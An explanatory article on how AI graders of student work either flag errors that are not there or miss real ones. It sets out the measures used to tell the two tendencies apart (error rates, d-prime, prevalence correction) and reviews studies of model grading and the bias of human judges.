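# Over-reporting and overlooking errors: how AI graders of student work go wrong in two directions

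## The two ways an automated grader can be wrong

Automated grading uses software to judge student work, now often a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. The software may also be a vision-language model, which accepts images as well and so can read handwriting. These graders can over-report, which means flagging an error where there is none, or overlook, which means passing work that contains an error. Either mistake can involve a whole piece of work or only part of it.

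One chemistry exam at ETH Zurich produced clear cases of both. For *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) ran the papers of 296 students through o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, while teaching assistants marked the same papers as usual. One task asked for a balanced equation for making sodium hydride from its elements, 2 Na + H₂ → 2 NaH. The model gave full marks to a student who wrote 2 Na⁺ + H₂⁻ → 2 NaH, where the atoms balance but the charges do not, because the left side has a net charge of +1 and the right side has none. In another task, students had to sketch how the outer electrons of a nickel ion spread over two energy levels, with an arrow for each electron. A correct sketch has two arrows in the upper level. One student drew this correctly, with an upright energy axis next to it. The teaching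 assistant gave full credit, but the model counted the axis as a third electron and awarded nothing.

The model gave a lower mark than the teaching assistants on 24% of the exam's 13,616 marked parts and a higher mark on 14%. Not all of these differences were the model's errors, because the teaching assistants often gave some credit for a serious attempt that the rubric did not cover, and they occasionally misread an answer.

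### What goes in and what comes out

A general-purpose model can mark an exam without being specially adapted for the task. A teacher or developer writes a prompt, the instructions and material given to the model, and the model replies with text. The prompt contains the question and the student's answer, and may also contain a rubric (a list of what earns and loses points) and a reference solution (a correct worked answer for comparison). In Zurich, the prompt included two images, the student's page and the matching rubric page, and instructions to match each part to its rubric entry, apply the partial-credit rules, and return the points with a short explanation.

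Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, write the task as a function:

f(x, q, Cⱼ, Dⱼ, mⱼ) = ŝⱼ, with 0 ≤ ŝⱼ ≤ mⱼ

Here x is the scanned answer, q is the question together with its reference answer, and Cⱼ is the one criterion being judged. Dⱼ describes weaker and stronger work on that criterion, mⱼ is the maximum mark for it, and ŝⱼ is the resulting mark. An answer with four criteria goes through the model four times. Each time, the model returns a line of text with a score and a justification, and an ordinary program extracts the number and limits it to the permitted range. This limit is needed because a model can break a rule in its prompt. The Zurich grader, which had no such safeguard, awarded more than the maximum on three parts and gave some students negative totals on a true-or-false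 task whose rubric set a minimum of zero.

Other set-ups divide the work differently. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model first transcribed calculus quizzes from the University of California, Irvine, into typesetting code. A model then compared the transcript with a reference solution and a rubric. It graded each answer twice, once with a strict point-by-point rubric and once with a looser one, and the higher score counted. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) gave nearly the whole procedure to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model work through files on its own. Claude Code received three rubric files, sixty handwritten papers in Arabic and English, and a single instruction. It divided the papers among ten copies of the model and finished in about 45 minutes.

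An automated grader's output can be a verdict of right or wrong, a mark on a scale, a written comment, or a mixture of these. Researchers can also ask a model questions about a piece of work directly, as Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* with images of schoolchildren's handwritten mathematics. Some of their questions need only a yes or a no, such as whether the student put the decimal point in the right place. Another is open-ended: "What errors does the student make in their response?"

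### Four outcomes, and two ways of naming them

Once the output comes down to whether the work contains an error, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Grader flags an error | Grader passes the work |
|---|---|---|
| **The work contains an error** | Correct flag (true positive) | Overlooking (false negative) |
| **The work contains no error** | Over-reporting (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

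From here on, "positive" means that the grader flagged an error, much as a positive medical test means that the test found signs of disease. The choice of row depends on the gold label, which is the judgement that testers treat as the truth, usually a teacher's.

Marks on a scale can be placed in the table only after someone picks a cutoff. Cvengros and Kortemeyer count a part as correct if its score reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. Suppose a teacher gives 1.5 points out of 2 and the model gives 1. With the cutoff at one half, both marks count as correct. With the cutoff at three quarters, only the teacher's does, so the model has over-reported an error. A count of errors in either direction therefore means little unless the cutoff is also given.

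The names are even more confusing, because many researchers use the opposite convention. They take "positive" to mean "answer accepted", so their "false negative" is over-reporting and their "false positive" is overlooking. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), for example, Jin and Chen use "false negative" for correct code that a model rejects. Cvengros and Kortemeyer use the terms the same way, as do Li, Hsu and colleagues in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), a study of students' reactions to a grader that returned only right or wrong.

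The reversal also affects statistics calculated from these counts, such as recall, which is the share of real positives that a grader identifies. If "positive" means "error flagged", a recall of 0.9 means that the grader missed one in ten faulty answers. If it means "answer accepted", the same recall means that the grader rejected one in ten sound answers.

The term "false positive" has other meanings too. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), it is a rubric item that the model ticked and the human grader did not. Whether that helps or hurts the student depends on the item: wrongly ticking "finds the correct ratio" adds a point, while wrongly ticking "sign error" would deduct one. In a separate part of their analysis, Cvengros and Kortemeyer treat each possible score as its own category. A false positive for "0.25 points" is then any part that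 the model scored at 0.25 and the teaching assistant did not, whether the assistant's score was higher or lower.

### Whole answer, single step, written comment

Both kinds of mistake can affect a whole answer, as with the sodium hydride equation, a single step of a solution, or a single rubric item. Mistakes on steps and items are easy to miss because they can cancel. If a grader wrongly withholds a point on one item and wrongly gives a point on the next, the total does not change. In the Zurich exam, the human marks accounted for between 61% and 85% of the variation in the model's marks on each of the six problems, but for 91% on the exam total. Cvengros and Kortemeyer attribute the rise to this cancelling, and note that it fails when the errors tend to go in the same direction.

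AlGhamdi's results show that an automated grader can closely track human totals and still disagree with humans on individual items. On twenty papers, the correlation between Claude Code's totals and the human totals was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. But on two items about screen refresh rates, agreement was only 0.26 and 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These items asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice, and the model tended to award marks for definitions of hertz and frames per second that were in the answer but did not address the advice. The model was overlooking faults in the answers to these items, which barely shows in the totals.

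Over-reporting at this level can also be confined to a single answer. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), a student gave a Fourier coefficient (a number describing one frequency in a signal) as 0.25∠−90°. In its explanation, the grader correctly noted that this equals −j/4, but then rejected it as the wrong value.

A calculus answer from Irvine shows that whether a grader has made an error can depend on the level at which it is judged. The student had to integrate s ln s, for three points. They tried an unhelpful substitution, abandoned it without crossing it out, then started again and reached the correct result. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which graded the answer, accepted the result but took off a point for the abandoned lines. The criticism was fair as a remark on those lines, but deducting a point from a complete and correct solution was over-reporting. The deduction disappeared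 when Yu and colleagues added an instruction not to penalise false starts that the student later corrects.

The written comment is a separate level because it can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Another Irvine student had to integrate cos³t sin²t. The student set u = cos²t, replaced sin²t with 1 − u, and stopped well short of an answer. The solution was unfinished, so the model was right not to give it full marks. But its comment called the student's steps invalid, on the ground that cos²t = u does not imply sin²t = 1 − u, "since sin²t = 1 − cos²t". With u = cos²t, that identity is what makes the student's step correct. The comment therefore reported a mistake that the student had not made, and a check of the verdict alone would not have caught this.

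A grader can also make the opposite error, giving a low mark with a comment that leaves out what the student got wrong. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compares a teacher's comments with those of three commercial models on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. For answers the teacher had given 0 to 2 points out of 10, the teacher's comments pointed to a misconception in 31.5% of cases and the models' comments in 5% to 7%. The models mostly listed what was missing. These figures are rough because Zhao and colleagues searched for words such as "incorrect", and the teacher's comments were more than twice as long. Still, vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

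The accuracy of comments varies widely between studies. AlGhamdi judged Claude Code's comments fully accurate on 92.8% of the items where students had lost marks and on 97.8% of those with full credit, though one person set the exam, marked it and assessed the comments. In Irvine, more than twenty outside reviewers checked 3,851 graded answers, assessing both the comment and how well the score followed the rubric. They found 79.8% of the evaluations fully correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the model was sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient. It penalised valid methods that the rubric did not list, and it was lenient towards explanations that had the expected form but contained bad reasoning.

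Some systems return a comment but no mark, so any error is in the comment itself. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), two human raters found the feedback on physics problems correct in 51 of 64 cases. In two of the other cases, the system classified a correct approach as incorrect, once because the students had defined their axes unusually.

Not every false statement in a comment belongs in the table. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback in which the model added birds and fishes to a statistics question about owners of dogs and cats. This invention counts as over-reporting only if the comment also blames the student for something.

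### Why the direction matters

Suppose 40 out of 100 student answers contain an error. A strict grader catches all 40 but also flags 15 of the 60 correct answers, so 15 students lose marks for correct work. A lenient grader passes all 60 correct answers but misses 15 of the 40 faulty ones, so 15 students are told that their faulty answers are correct. Both graders are 85% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes.

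Real graders differ in this way too. The three models that Zhao and colleagues compared followed the teacher's marks about equally well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.82. Yet on a ten-point scale, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 0.55 points below the teacher on average, and Qwen-flash 1.28 points above, so the same work would average almost two points higher with Qwen-flash. The third model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, was within 0.06 points of the teacher on average because its generous and harsh marks balanced out, but its individual marks were still off by 1.22 points. Lucy and colleagues found a similar split when they asked models directly about errors in handwritten mathematics. Some models tended to report errors that were not there, and others tended to miss real ones.

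The direction of an error also affects whether it comes to light. Students have a reason to contest a mark that is too low, but Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out that they seldom complain about points they did not earn.

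## Measuring each tendency separately

The strict and lenient graders are both 85% accurate, but dividing each count of mistakes by the number of answers where that mistake was possible shows how they differ. The strict grader has an over-reporting rate of 15/60, or 25%, and a miss rate of zero. The lenient grader has an over-reporting rate of zero and a miss rate of 15/40, or 37.5%.

The over-reporting rate is the share of error-free items that a grader flags, and the miss rate is the share of items with a real error that it passes. A tester needs both error-free and faulty items to measure the two rates. Over-reporting can't be measured on a test set of only faulty answers, and a grader that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. Both rates also depend on the gold labels being correct, and teachers sometimes disagree about those labels.

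### Rates, accuracy and prevalence

In the formulas below, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. "Positive" still means "error flagged". Prevalence, written π, is the share of items that contain an error.

| Measure | From the counts | From the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reporting rate, F | FP / (FP + TN) | |
| Miss rate, M | FN / (FN + TP) | |
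| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | π(1 − M) + (1 − π)(1 − F) |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | ½ [(1 − M) + (1 − F)] |
| Share of flags that are true | TP / (TP + FP) | π(1 − M) / [π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F] |

Two invented graders each mark 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain an error. Grader A flags errors readily, with an over-reporting rate of 15% and a miss rate of 5%. Grader B flags them less readily, with an over-reporting rate of 3% and a miss rate of 40%. A catches 190 of the 200 faulty answers and passes 680 of the 800 sound ones, so it is right 870 times. B catches only 120 of the faulty answers but passes 776 of the sound ones, so it is right 896 times. In a weaker class, where 600 of the 1,000 answers contain an error, A is right 910 times and B only 748 times.

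| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 20% of answers faulty | 87.0% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy, 60% of answers faulty | 91.0% | 74.8% |
| Balanced accuracy, any class | 90.0% | 78.5% |
| Share of flags that are true, 20% faulty | 61% | 83% |
| Share of flags that are true, 60% faulty | 90% | 97% |

The ranking by accuracy reverses, although neither grader has changed. Accuracy is an average of a grader's success rates on faulty and sound work, weighted by how common each is. When most answers are sound, B's low over-reporting rate carries more weight than its many misses. The two graders are equally accurate when about 25.5% of the answers are faulty. B is more accurate below that share, and A is more accurate above it. A grader's accuracy on one exam is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a harder exam, even if both of its rates stay the same.

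Balanced accuracy removes this problem by giving faulty and sound work equal weight. A grader that never flags anything would be 80% accurate in the stronger class, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Balanced accuracy still combines the two kinds of mistake into one number, though. A grader that overlooks 15% of faulty work and wrongly flags 5% of sound work has the same balanced accuracy as one with those rates reversed.

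A more practical measure is precision, the share of flagged answers that contain an error. In the stronger class, A flags 310 answers, of which 190 are faulty, so 39% of its flags are false. If only 5% of the answers were faulty, 75% of its flags would be false, even with the same over-reporting rate of 15%. A teacher who looks only at flagged work could easily mistake this improvement in the students' answers for a decline in the grader.

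There is a similar effect in the other direction among answers the graders pass. In the stronger class, about 1% of the answers A passes contain an error, compared with 9% for B. In the weaker class, these figures rise to 8% and 38%.

### Discrimination and threshold

Grader A has fewer misses than grader B but more false flags. It might be better at telling faulty work from sound work, or it might need less evidence before it flags an error. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example to measure how well a listener can tell a faint tone from silence.

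*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives several examples of why it matters to distinguish a person's threshold for reporting something from their ability to detect it. Radiologists used to classify the same X-ray differently, which disturbed their profession until researchers discovered that different thresholds partly explained the disagreement. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved. The remedies for that would not help an inspector who had become worse at seeing the faults.

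In grading, the theory treats each piece of work as producing some amount of evidence that it contains an error. Faulty work produces more on average, but a sound answer in untidy handwriting may produce a lot, and a subtle mistake may produce very little. The amounts from sound work and from faulty work form two overlapping bell curves. The grader flags every item whose evidence exceeds its threshold, so the over-reporting rate is the share of the sound-work curve above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of the faulty-work curve below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases over-reporting. Both rates can fall together only if the curves overlap less. The theory can describe the pattern of a language model's verdicts even if the model never calculates such a quantity.

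Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The measure of threshold, c, is the distance from the point where the curves cross to the place where the grader starts flagging:

d′ = z(1 − M) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(1 − M) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.95) is 1.645 because 95% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Spreadsheets and statistics programs include this function. A d′ of zero means that the grader cannot tell faulty work from sound work. A negative c means that it leans towards flagging, a positive c that it leans towards passing, and a c of zero that its two error rates are equal. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the sign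 of c. Psychologists also call d′ "sensitivity", but in medicine that word means the share of real cases that a test detects, which is 1 − M here.

For grader A, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.15) = −1.036, so d′ is about 2.68 and c about −0.30. For grader B, z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.03) = −1.881, so d′ is about 2.13 and c about 0.81. A leans slightly towards flagging and B strongly towards passing, but A is also better at telling errors from sound answers. If B lowered its threshold until it missed only 5% of errors, as A does, it would flag 31% of sound answers, about twice A's rate. If A raised its threshold until it flagged only 3% of sound answers, as B does, it would miss 21% of errors, compared with B's 40%. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which neither d′ nor c measures.

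These calculations assume that both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. If either assumption is wrong, d′ changes when the threshold moves, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly doubtful. There is reason to doubt it in grading, since faulty work ranges from glaring blunders to a single lost minus sign and may well vary more than sound work.

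A tester cannot check either assumption from yes-or-no verdicts alone, but can with graded ratings. Suppose a grader rates its suspicion of an error from 1 to 6. The tester can count only a 6 as a flag, then a 5 or a 6, and so on, which gives five pairs of rates from the same set of answers. Plotting 1 − M against F for each pair gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the tester converts both axes to z values and the evidence is normally distributed, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is the spread of the sound-work curve divided by that of the faulty-work curve, so a slope of 1 means the spreads are equal.

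The area under the ROC curve also measures discrimination without depending on any one threshold. It is the probability that the grader, shown one faulty and one sound answer side by side, would pick out the faulty one. If both assumptions hold, the area follows from d′ and is 97% for A and 93% for B.

A rate of exactly 0 or 1, which occurs easily in small tests, makes z infinite, so neither formula works. Suppose a grader flags 36 of 40 faulty answers and none of 50 sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common repairs. One replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items behind the rate. This raises the grader's over-reporting rate from 0 to 0.01 and gives a d′ of 3.61. The other adds 0.5 to each count of flags (correct and false) and 1 to each count of items (faulty and sound), which gives a d′ of 3.56. Its advocates recommend it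 for all data, not just extreme rates.

The two repairs nearly agree, but the result depends heavily on the size of the test. With no flags on 500 sound answers instead of 50, the first repair would give a d′ of 4.37. Any report of a zero rate should therefore include the number of items tested. A grader with a true over-reporting rate of 5.8% still has a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 50 sound answers.

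### Recovering the true share of errors

Sometimes a teacher needs to know how common a mistake is in a class, perhaps to decide whether to reteach a topic. The share of answers a grader flags is a poor guide. In the class where 20% of the answers are faulty, grader A flags 31% and grader B flags 14.4%.

If both rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. The flagged share p consists of the faulty answers that the grader catches and the sound answers that it wrongly flags:

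p = π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives

π = (p − F) / (1 − M − F)

For A, this is (0.31 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.20. For B, it is (0.144 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.20. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen used it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is.

The same algebra shows whether the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. The flagged share equals the true share only when false flags and misses balance, which happens at π = F / (F + M). That is when 75% of the answers are faulty for A, and 7% for B. Most ordinary classes fall between these two values, so A makes the students look weaker than they are and B makes them look stronger.

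The denominator, 1 − M − F, is called Youden's J. It is the rate at which the grader flags faulty work minus the rate at which it flags sound work, and it is 0.80 for A and 0.57 for B. As J approaches zero, the flagged share carries less information about the class and dividing by J magnifies every inaccuracy in the other numbers, until at zero the correction is impossible.

In practice, a teacher has to estimate F and M by checking a sample of the grader's verdicts, so the corrected figure inherits the uncertainty in both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for language models that assess other models' answers. They use "positive" to mean "correct". Rewritten for flagged errors, their formula for the variance of the corrected share is

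Var(π) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/n₀ + π² M(1 − M)/n₁ ] / (1 − M − F)²

Here n is the number of answers in the class, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty answers in the checked sample. The first term accounts for chance variation in the class, and the other two account for uncertainty about F and M.

Suppose a teacher has estimated A's two rates from a separate sample of 100 sound and 100 faulty answers. The corrected share is still 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%. If the two rates were known exactly, the interval would run from about 16% to 24%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the over-reporting rate, because 80% of the class's answers are sound and a small error in F affects all of them. Checking 160 sound and 40 faulty answers, the same total of 200 answers, would narrow the interval to about 13% to 27%. Lee and colleagues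 propose first checking a small pilot sample, perhaps ten answers of each kind, to find a good split.

Resampling by computer also gives a confidence interval, without a variance formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a classifier that decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The computer drew a new set of papers and new values for both recognition rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For an exam, the computer would draw students instead of papers.

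The correction can give impossible results when the sample is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one set of films, the human labels included only three items that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing, because p is then zero and the formula can only give zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored automated customer transactions flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23.

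The correction also requires the two rates to be the same in the class as in the checked sample. Lee and colleagues show that the share of faulty answers can differ between the class and the sample, as long as the grader's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. On a real exam, it could also depend on the topic, the handwriting, or how subtle the errors are. Suppose a teacher uses last year's over-reporting rate of 15% for A, but the rate on this year's exam is 10%. If 20% of this year's answers are faulty, A would flag 27% of all answers, and the corrected estimate would be 15%.

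Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how misleading such borrowed rates can be. AI judges marked two language models' answers to biology questions, and one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. A school would run the same risk if it compared two classes, or two years, using error rates measured in only one of them.

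In an alternative method, prediction-powered inference, the teacher checks a sample from the class itself and notes the share t that is really faulty. The estimate is then t + λ(p − s), where s is the share of the sample that the grader flags and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the grader is uninformative, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches t. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better with weak AI judges than the Rogan–Gladen correction did. But the teacher must check a new sample for each class, and Lee and colleagues show that the method can give a wrong estimate if the sample differs from the class.

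### Severity in points

Severity is the average signed difference between a grader's marks and the teacher's reference marks. A value of −0.6 means the grader gives, on average, 0.6 points fewer than the teacher. Severity affects students' grades, but it is a poor measure of whether the grader finds the right errors.

Suppose ten answers are each worth 10 points. Five are perfect, and the other five each contain one error that should lose 2 points. Grader C finds all five errors and deducts the right amount for each, but it also reports a nonexistent error in three perfect answers and takes 2 points off each. Grader D flags only the five faulty answers, but deducts 4 points instead of 2 from three of them. Both have a severity of −0.6. C has an over-reporting rate of 60%, while D has a rate of zero and needs only a better scale of deductions. Grader E reports a nonexistent error in three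 perfect answers and gives full marks to three faulty ones. Its severity is zero, which makes it look fair on average, but it is wrong about six of the ten answers.

When each answer contains at most one error, severity breaks down into three parts:

severity = πMb − (1 − π)Fa − π(1 − M)e

The first part is the points students gain from missed errors, each of which should have reduced the score by *b* points on average. The second is the points they lose to invented errors, with *a* points deducted for each. The third is the excess deduction, *e*, for errors the grader correctly finds.

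In the formula, severity also depends on prevalence. If every error costs 2 points and there are no excess deductions, A has a severity of −0.22 when 20% of answers are faulty and −0.06 when 60% are. A appears more lenient in the weaker class only because there are fewer sound answers in which to over-report errors and more errors to miss. B's severity rises from 0.11 to 0.46 for the same reason.

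Opposite errors can cancel in counts as well as in points. The catalogue judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. Its overall rate was off by 4 percentage points, but would have been off by 12 if all 24 mistakes had gone the same way.

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, report accuracy separately from how often models mark too high or too low. They tested six language models on 670 answers from a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana, which teaching assistants had already marked. Each model decided which rubric criteria an answer met. Five models were right on 85% to 90% of these decisions, and the smallest, Llama-8B, was right on 75%. On the hardest questions, Llama-8B marked about 45% of answers too high and about 5% too low.

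Most of the models were slightly strict on questions of medium difficulty and clearly generous on hard ones. The prevalence of errors could explain some of this. Students averaged 81% on the medium questions and 40% on the hard ones, so the models had many more chances to overlook errors on the hard questions. A grader with a constant over-reporting rate of 10% and miss rate of 30% would also look a little strict on the medium questions and generous on the hard ones. But such a grader would look strictest on the easy questions, where Poličar and colleagues found almost no lean in either direction. The models' rates must therefore have changed with difficulty as well.

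Changing the prompt had an effect much like moving a threshold. The models became stricter when given a rubric but no marked examples, and more generous when given examples but no rubric. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a school that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in students' marks.

### Checking a published table

*Seeing the Big Picture* by Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) shows that the labels in a table of outcomes can matter a great deal. In the first experiment, four vision-language models, all since superseded, marked 288 handwritten arithmetic answers from middle-school students in Ghana. The models had to transcribe each final answer and decide whether it was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 95% of the time, Claude 3.7 84%, GPT-4.1 79% and Claude 3.5 77%.

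The paper also breaks these results down into true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives, as percentages of all the answers. For Claude 3.5, these are 49.3%, 20.8%, 28.1% and 1.7%. True positives and false negatives together make up all the items that are really positive, however "positive" is defined. Every model marked the same 288 answers, so this sum must be the same for all four, but the reported figures give 70% for Claude 3.5, 64% for Claude 3.7, 54% for GPT-4.1 and 53.5% for Gemini.

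Adding the first and last columns instead gives 51% for every model, and the middle two columns always add up to 49%, so the headings "false negative" and "false positive" must be swapped. The paper's discussion supports this, since it gives Claude 3.5 a false-positive figure of 20.8%. Converted into whole answers, the percentages exactly fit groups of 147 and 141, one containing the correct answers and the other the incorrect ones.

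| Model | Wrong verdicts in the group of 141 | Wrong verdicts in the group of 147 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 60 (42.6%) | 5 (3.4%) | 2.01 |
| Claude 3.7 | 41 (29.1%) | 5 (3.4%) | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 (7.8%) | 4 (2.7%) | 3.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35 (24.8%) | 26 (17.7%) | 1.61 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the 147 answers or the 141 answers are the incorrect ones. It states that 51% of the students' answers were incorrect, which points to the 147. Claude 3.5 would then have flagged 43% of correct answers as wrong and missed only 3% of errors. But the discussion attributes Gemini's lead to its being less likely to accept wrong answers, which points to the 141. In that case, Claude 3.5 missed 43% of errors and flagged only 3% of correct answers as wrong.

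The second reading is more likely. The models recorded whether each answer was correct, so "positive" would naturally mean "correct", and it has that meaning throughout the discussion. The only mistake would then be that the paper gives 51% as the share of incorrect answers when it was the share of correct ones. The paper's precision and recall figures cannot show which reading is right, because they appear to be averages over both groups, but the data and analysis code in the study's public repository could.

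Henkel and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 tended to reject correct answers. On the second reading, it did so more often than the other three models, but its miss rate of 25% was still higher than its over-reporting rate of 18%.

Swapping the two groups changes the sign of c but does not affect d′, the measure of discrimination. For Claude 3.5, d′ is 2.01 either way, while c is 0.82 if the 141 answers are the incorrect ones and −0.82 if they are the correct ones. GPT-4.1 has a lower d′ than Claude 3.5 despite its slightly higher accuracy, because a lopsided threshold reduced Claude 3.5's accuracy more. With only 288 answers, a gap of 0.4 in d′ could easily be due to chance.

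## Deciding whether a reported mistake is real

The over-reporting and miss rates both depend on the gold label, which is the teacher's marking. If the AI grader flags a real error that the teacher missed, the flag counts as over-reporting. If it passes an answer that the teacher was wrong to mark down, the pass counts as a miss.

When a grader is judged against a teacher's marks, the teacher's mistakes can make a perfect grader look bad. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and the teacher misses a fifth of these but never flags sound work. The teacher passes 840 answers, of which 40 are faulty. A perfect grader flags those 40, so its apparent over-reporting rate is 40/840, or 4.8%. With the same teacher and a weaker class that gave 600 faulty answers, the rate would be 120/520, or 23%. If a teacher instead found every error but also marked down 5% of sound answers, the teacher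 would flag 240 answers in the stronger class, 40 of them sound. The perfect grader would pass those 40, giving it an apparent miss rate of 40/240, or 17%.

Medicine has the same problem when experts' readings are treated as the truth. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that unreliable readings make a test look worse than it is at recognising both the sick and the healthy. How much worse depends on how common the condition is and how well the experts agree.

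Label errors can also make a grader look more accurate than it is, because the grader and the teacher may both miss the same subtle mistake. Grader A from the previous section misses 10 of the 200 errors in the stronger class. If those 10 are all among the 40 that the teacher misses, A catches every error the teacher knows about, and its apparent miss rate is zero instead of 5%.

### Missed errors in an astronomy course

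In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, Ting and O'Briain (2025) tried to find out whether the model or the human grader was wrong when the two disagreed. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash on homework from a final-year course in statistics and machine learning for astronomers at Ohio State University. The sample was small, with ten students and four assignments each. The human graders were senior undergraduates who had recently taken the course, and their marks remained official.

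Claude's marks followed the human marks more closely than Gemini's did. With marks averaged by student, the human marks accounted for 83% of the variation in Claude's marks and 63% in Gemini's. Both models appeared stricter than the human graders, which Ting and O'Briain infer from regression slopes of 1.59 for Claude and 1.42 for Gemini. However, a slope describes how widely marks spread, not the average difference in points.

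They then compared the errors recorded by the models and the graders, question by question, to see whether the graders had missed real errors or the models had reported false ones. They conclude that the differences arose mainly because the graders missed errors. For example, Claude repeatedly caught transposed matrices in gradient calculations, a mistake that made students' algorithms wrong and that the graders often missed. The graders also penalised the same omission, such as a missing derivation, differently from one student to the next. Gemini was less reliable and sometimes took off many marks for acceptable choices in plot design.

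Ting and O'Briain do not say who decided which errors were real, or whether that person knew which reports came from Claude. The judges were most likely the authors, who also built the grading system. A typical human comment was two or three words long, such as "wrong calculation", while Claude wrote several sentences on what was wrong, why, and how to fix it. When Claude deducted marks and the human grader did not, a judge would therefore read a detailed argument for the deduction and almost nothing in defence of the human's decision. Nothing in the paper indicates that anyone looked for errors in the homework before reading Claude's argument, so there is no basis for treating the judgments as independent of it.

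A confident explanation could sway the judge more easily about a missing derivation, where the verdict depends on what the assignment required, than about a transposed matrix, which anyone can check against the mathematics.

The paper also gives no counts. If 60 of every 100 extra flags were real errors, missed errors would be the main explanation, but the other 40 would still be over-reports. The study is reasonable evidence that the undergraduate graders overlooked errors that Claude caught, but it doesn't show that Claude's over-reporting rate was low.

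### Judges who have seen the model's marks

AlGhamdi took more care over the order of the work, marking 35 exam papers before he looked at any of Claude Code's output. In the 20 papers he used to measure agreement, 116 of his 440 marks differed from Claude Code's by at least half a point. He re-examined these disagreements against the marking scheme and changed a mark in 18 of them. He raised eight of his own marks to match Claude Code's and revised three more for a separate reason. He overrode Claude Code's mark in the other seven, where it had rewarded keywords without understanding, misread a crossed-out choice or misinterpreted a drawing.

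All his agreement statistics, including the correlation of 0.97, use the revised marks. His corrections to his own marks might improve the gold label, although he made them knowing what the model had awarded. But he also corrected the model's marks, which removes some of the mistakes the test was meant to count. The effect on the correlation is probably small, but the revisions affected four of the twenty papers on one short-answer item.

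At Irvine, Yu and colleagues found that the AI's marks averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants'. They attribute most of the larger gaps in this direction to misread handwriting or lenient assistants. When outside reviewers marked answers from the same courses, the differences between their marks and the AI's centred on zero. This could mean the assistants were lenient, but the reviewers were checking the AI's output and using its rubric, which differed from the assistants', so their marks may have drifted towards the AI's. Yu and colleagues call the review only "partially decoupled".

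### When teachers disagree

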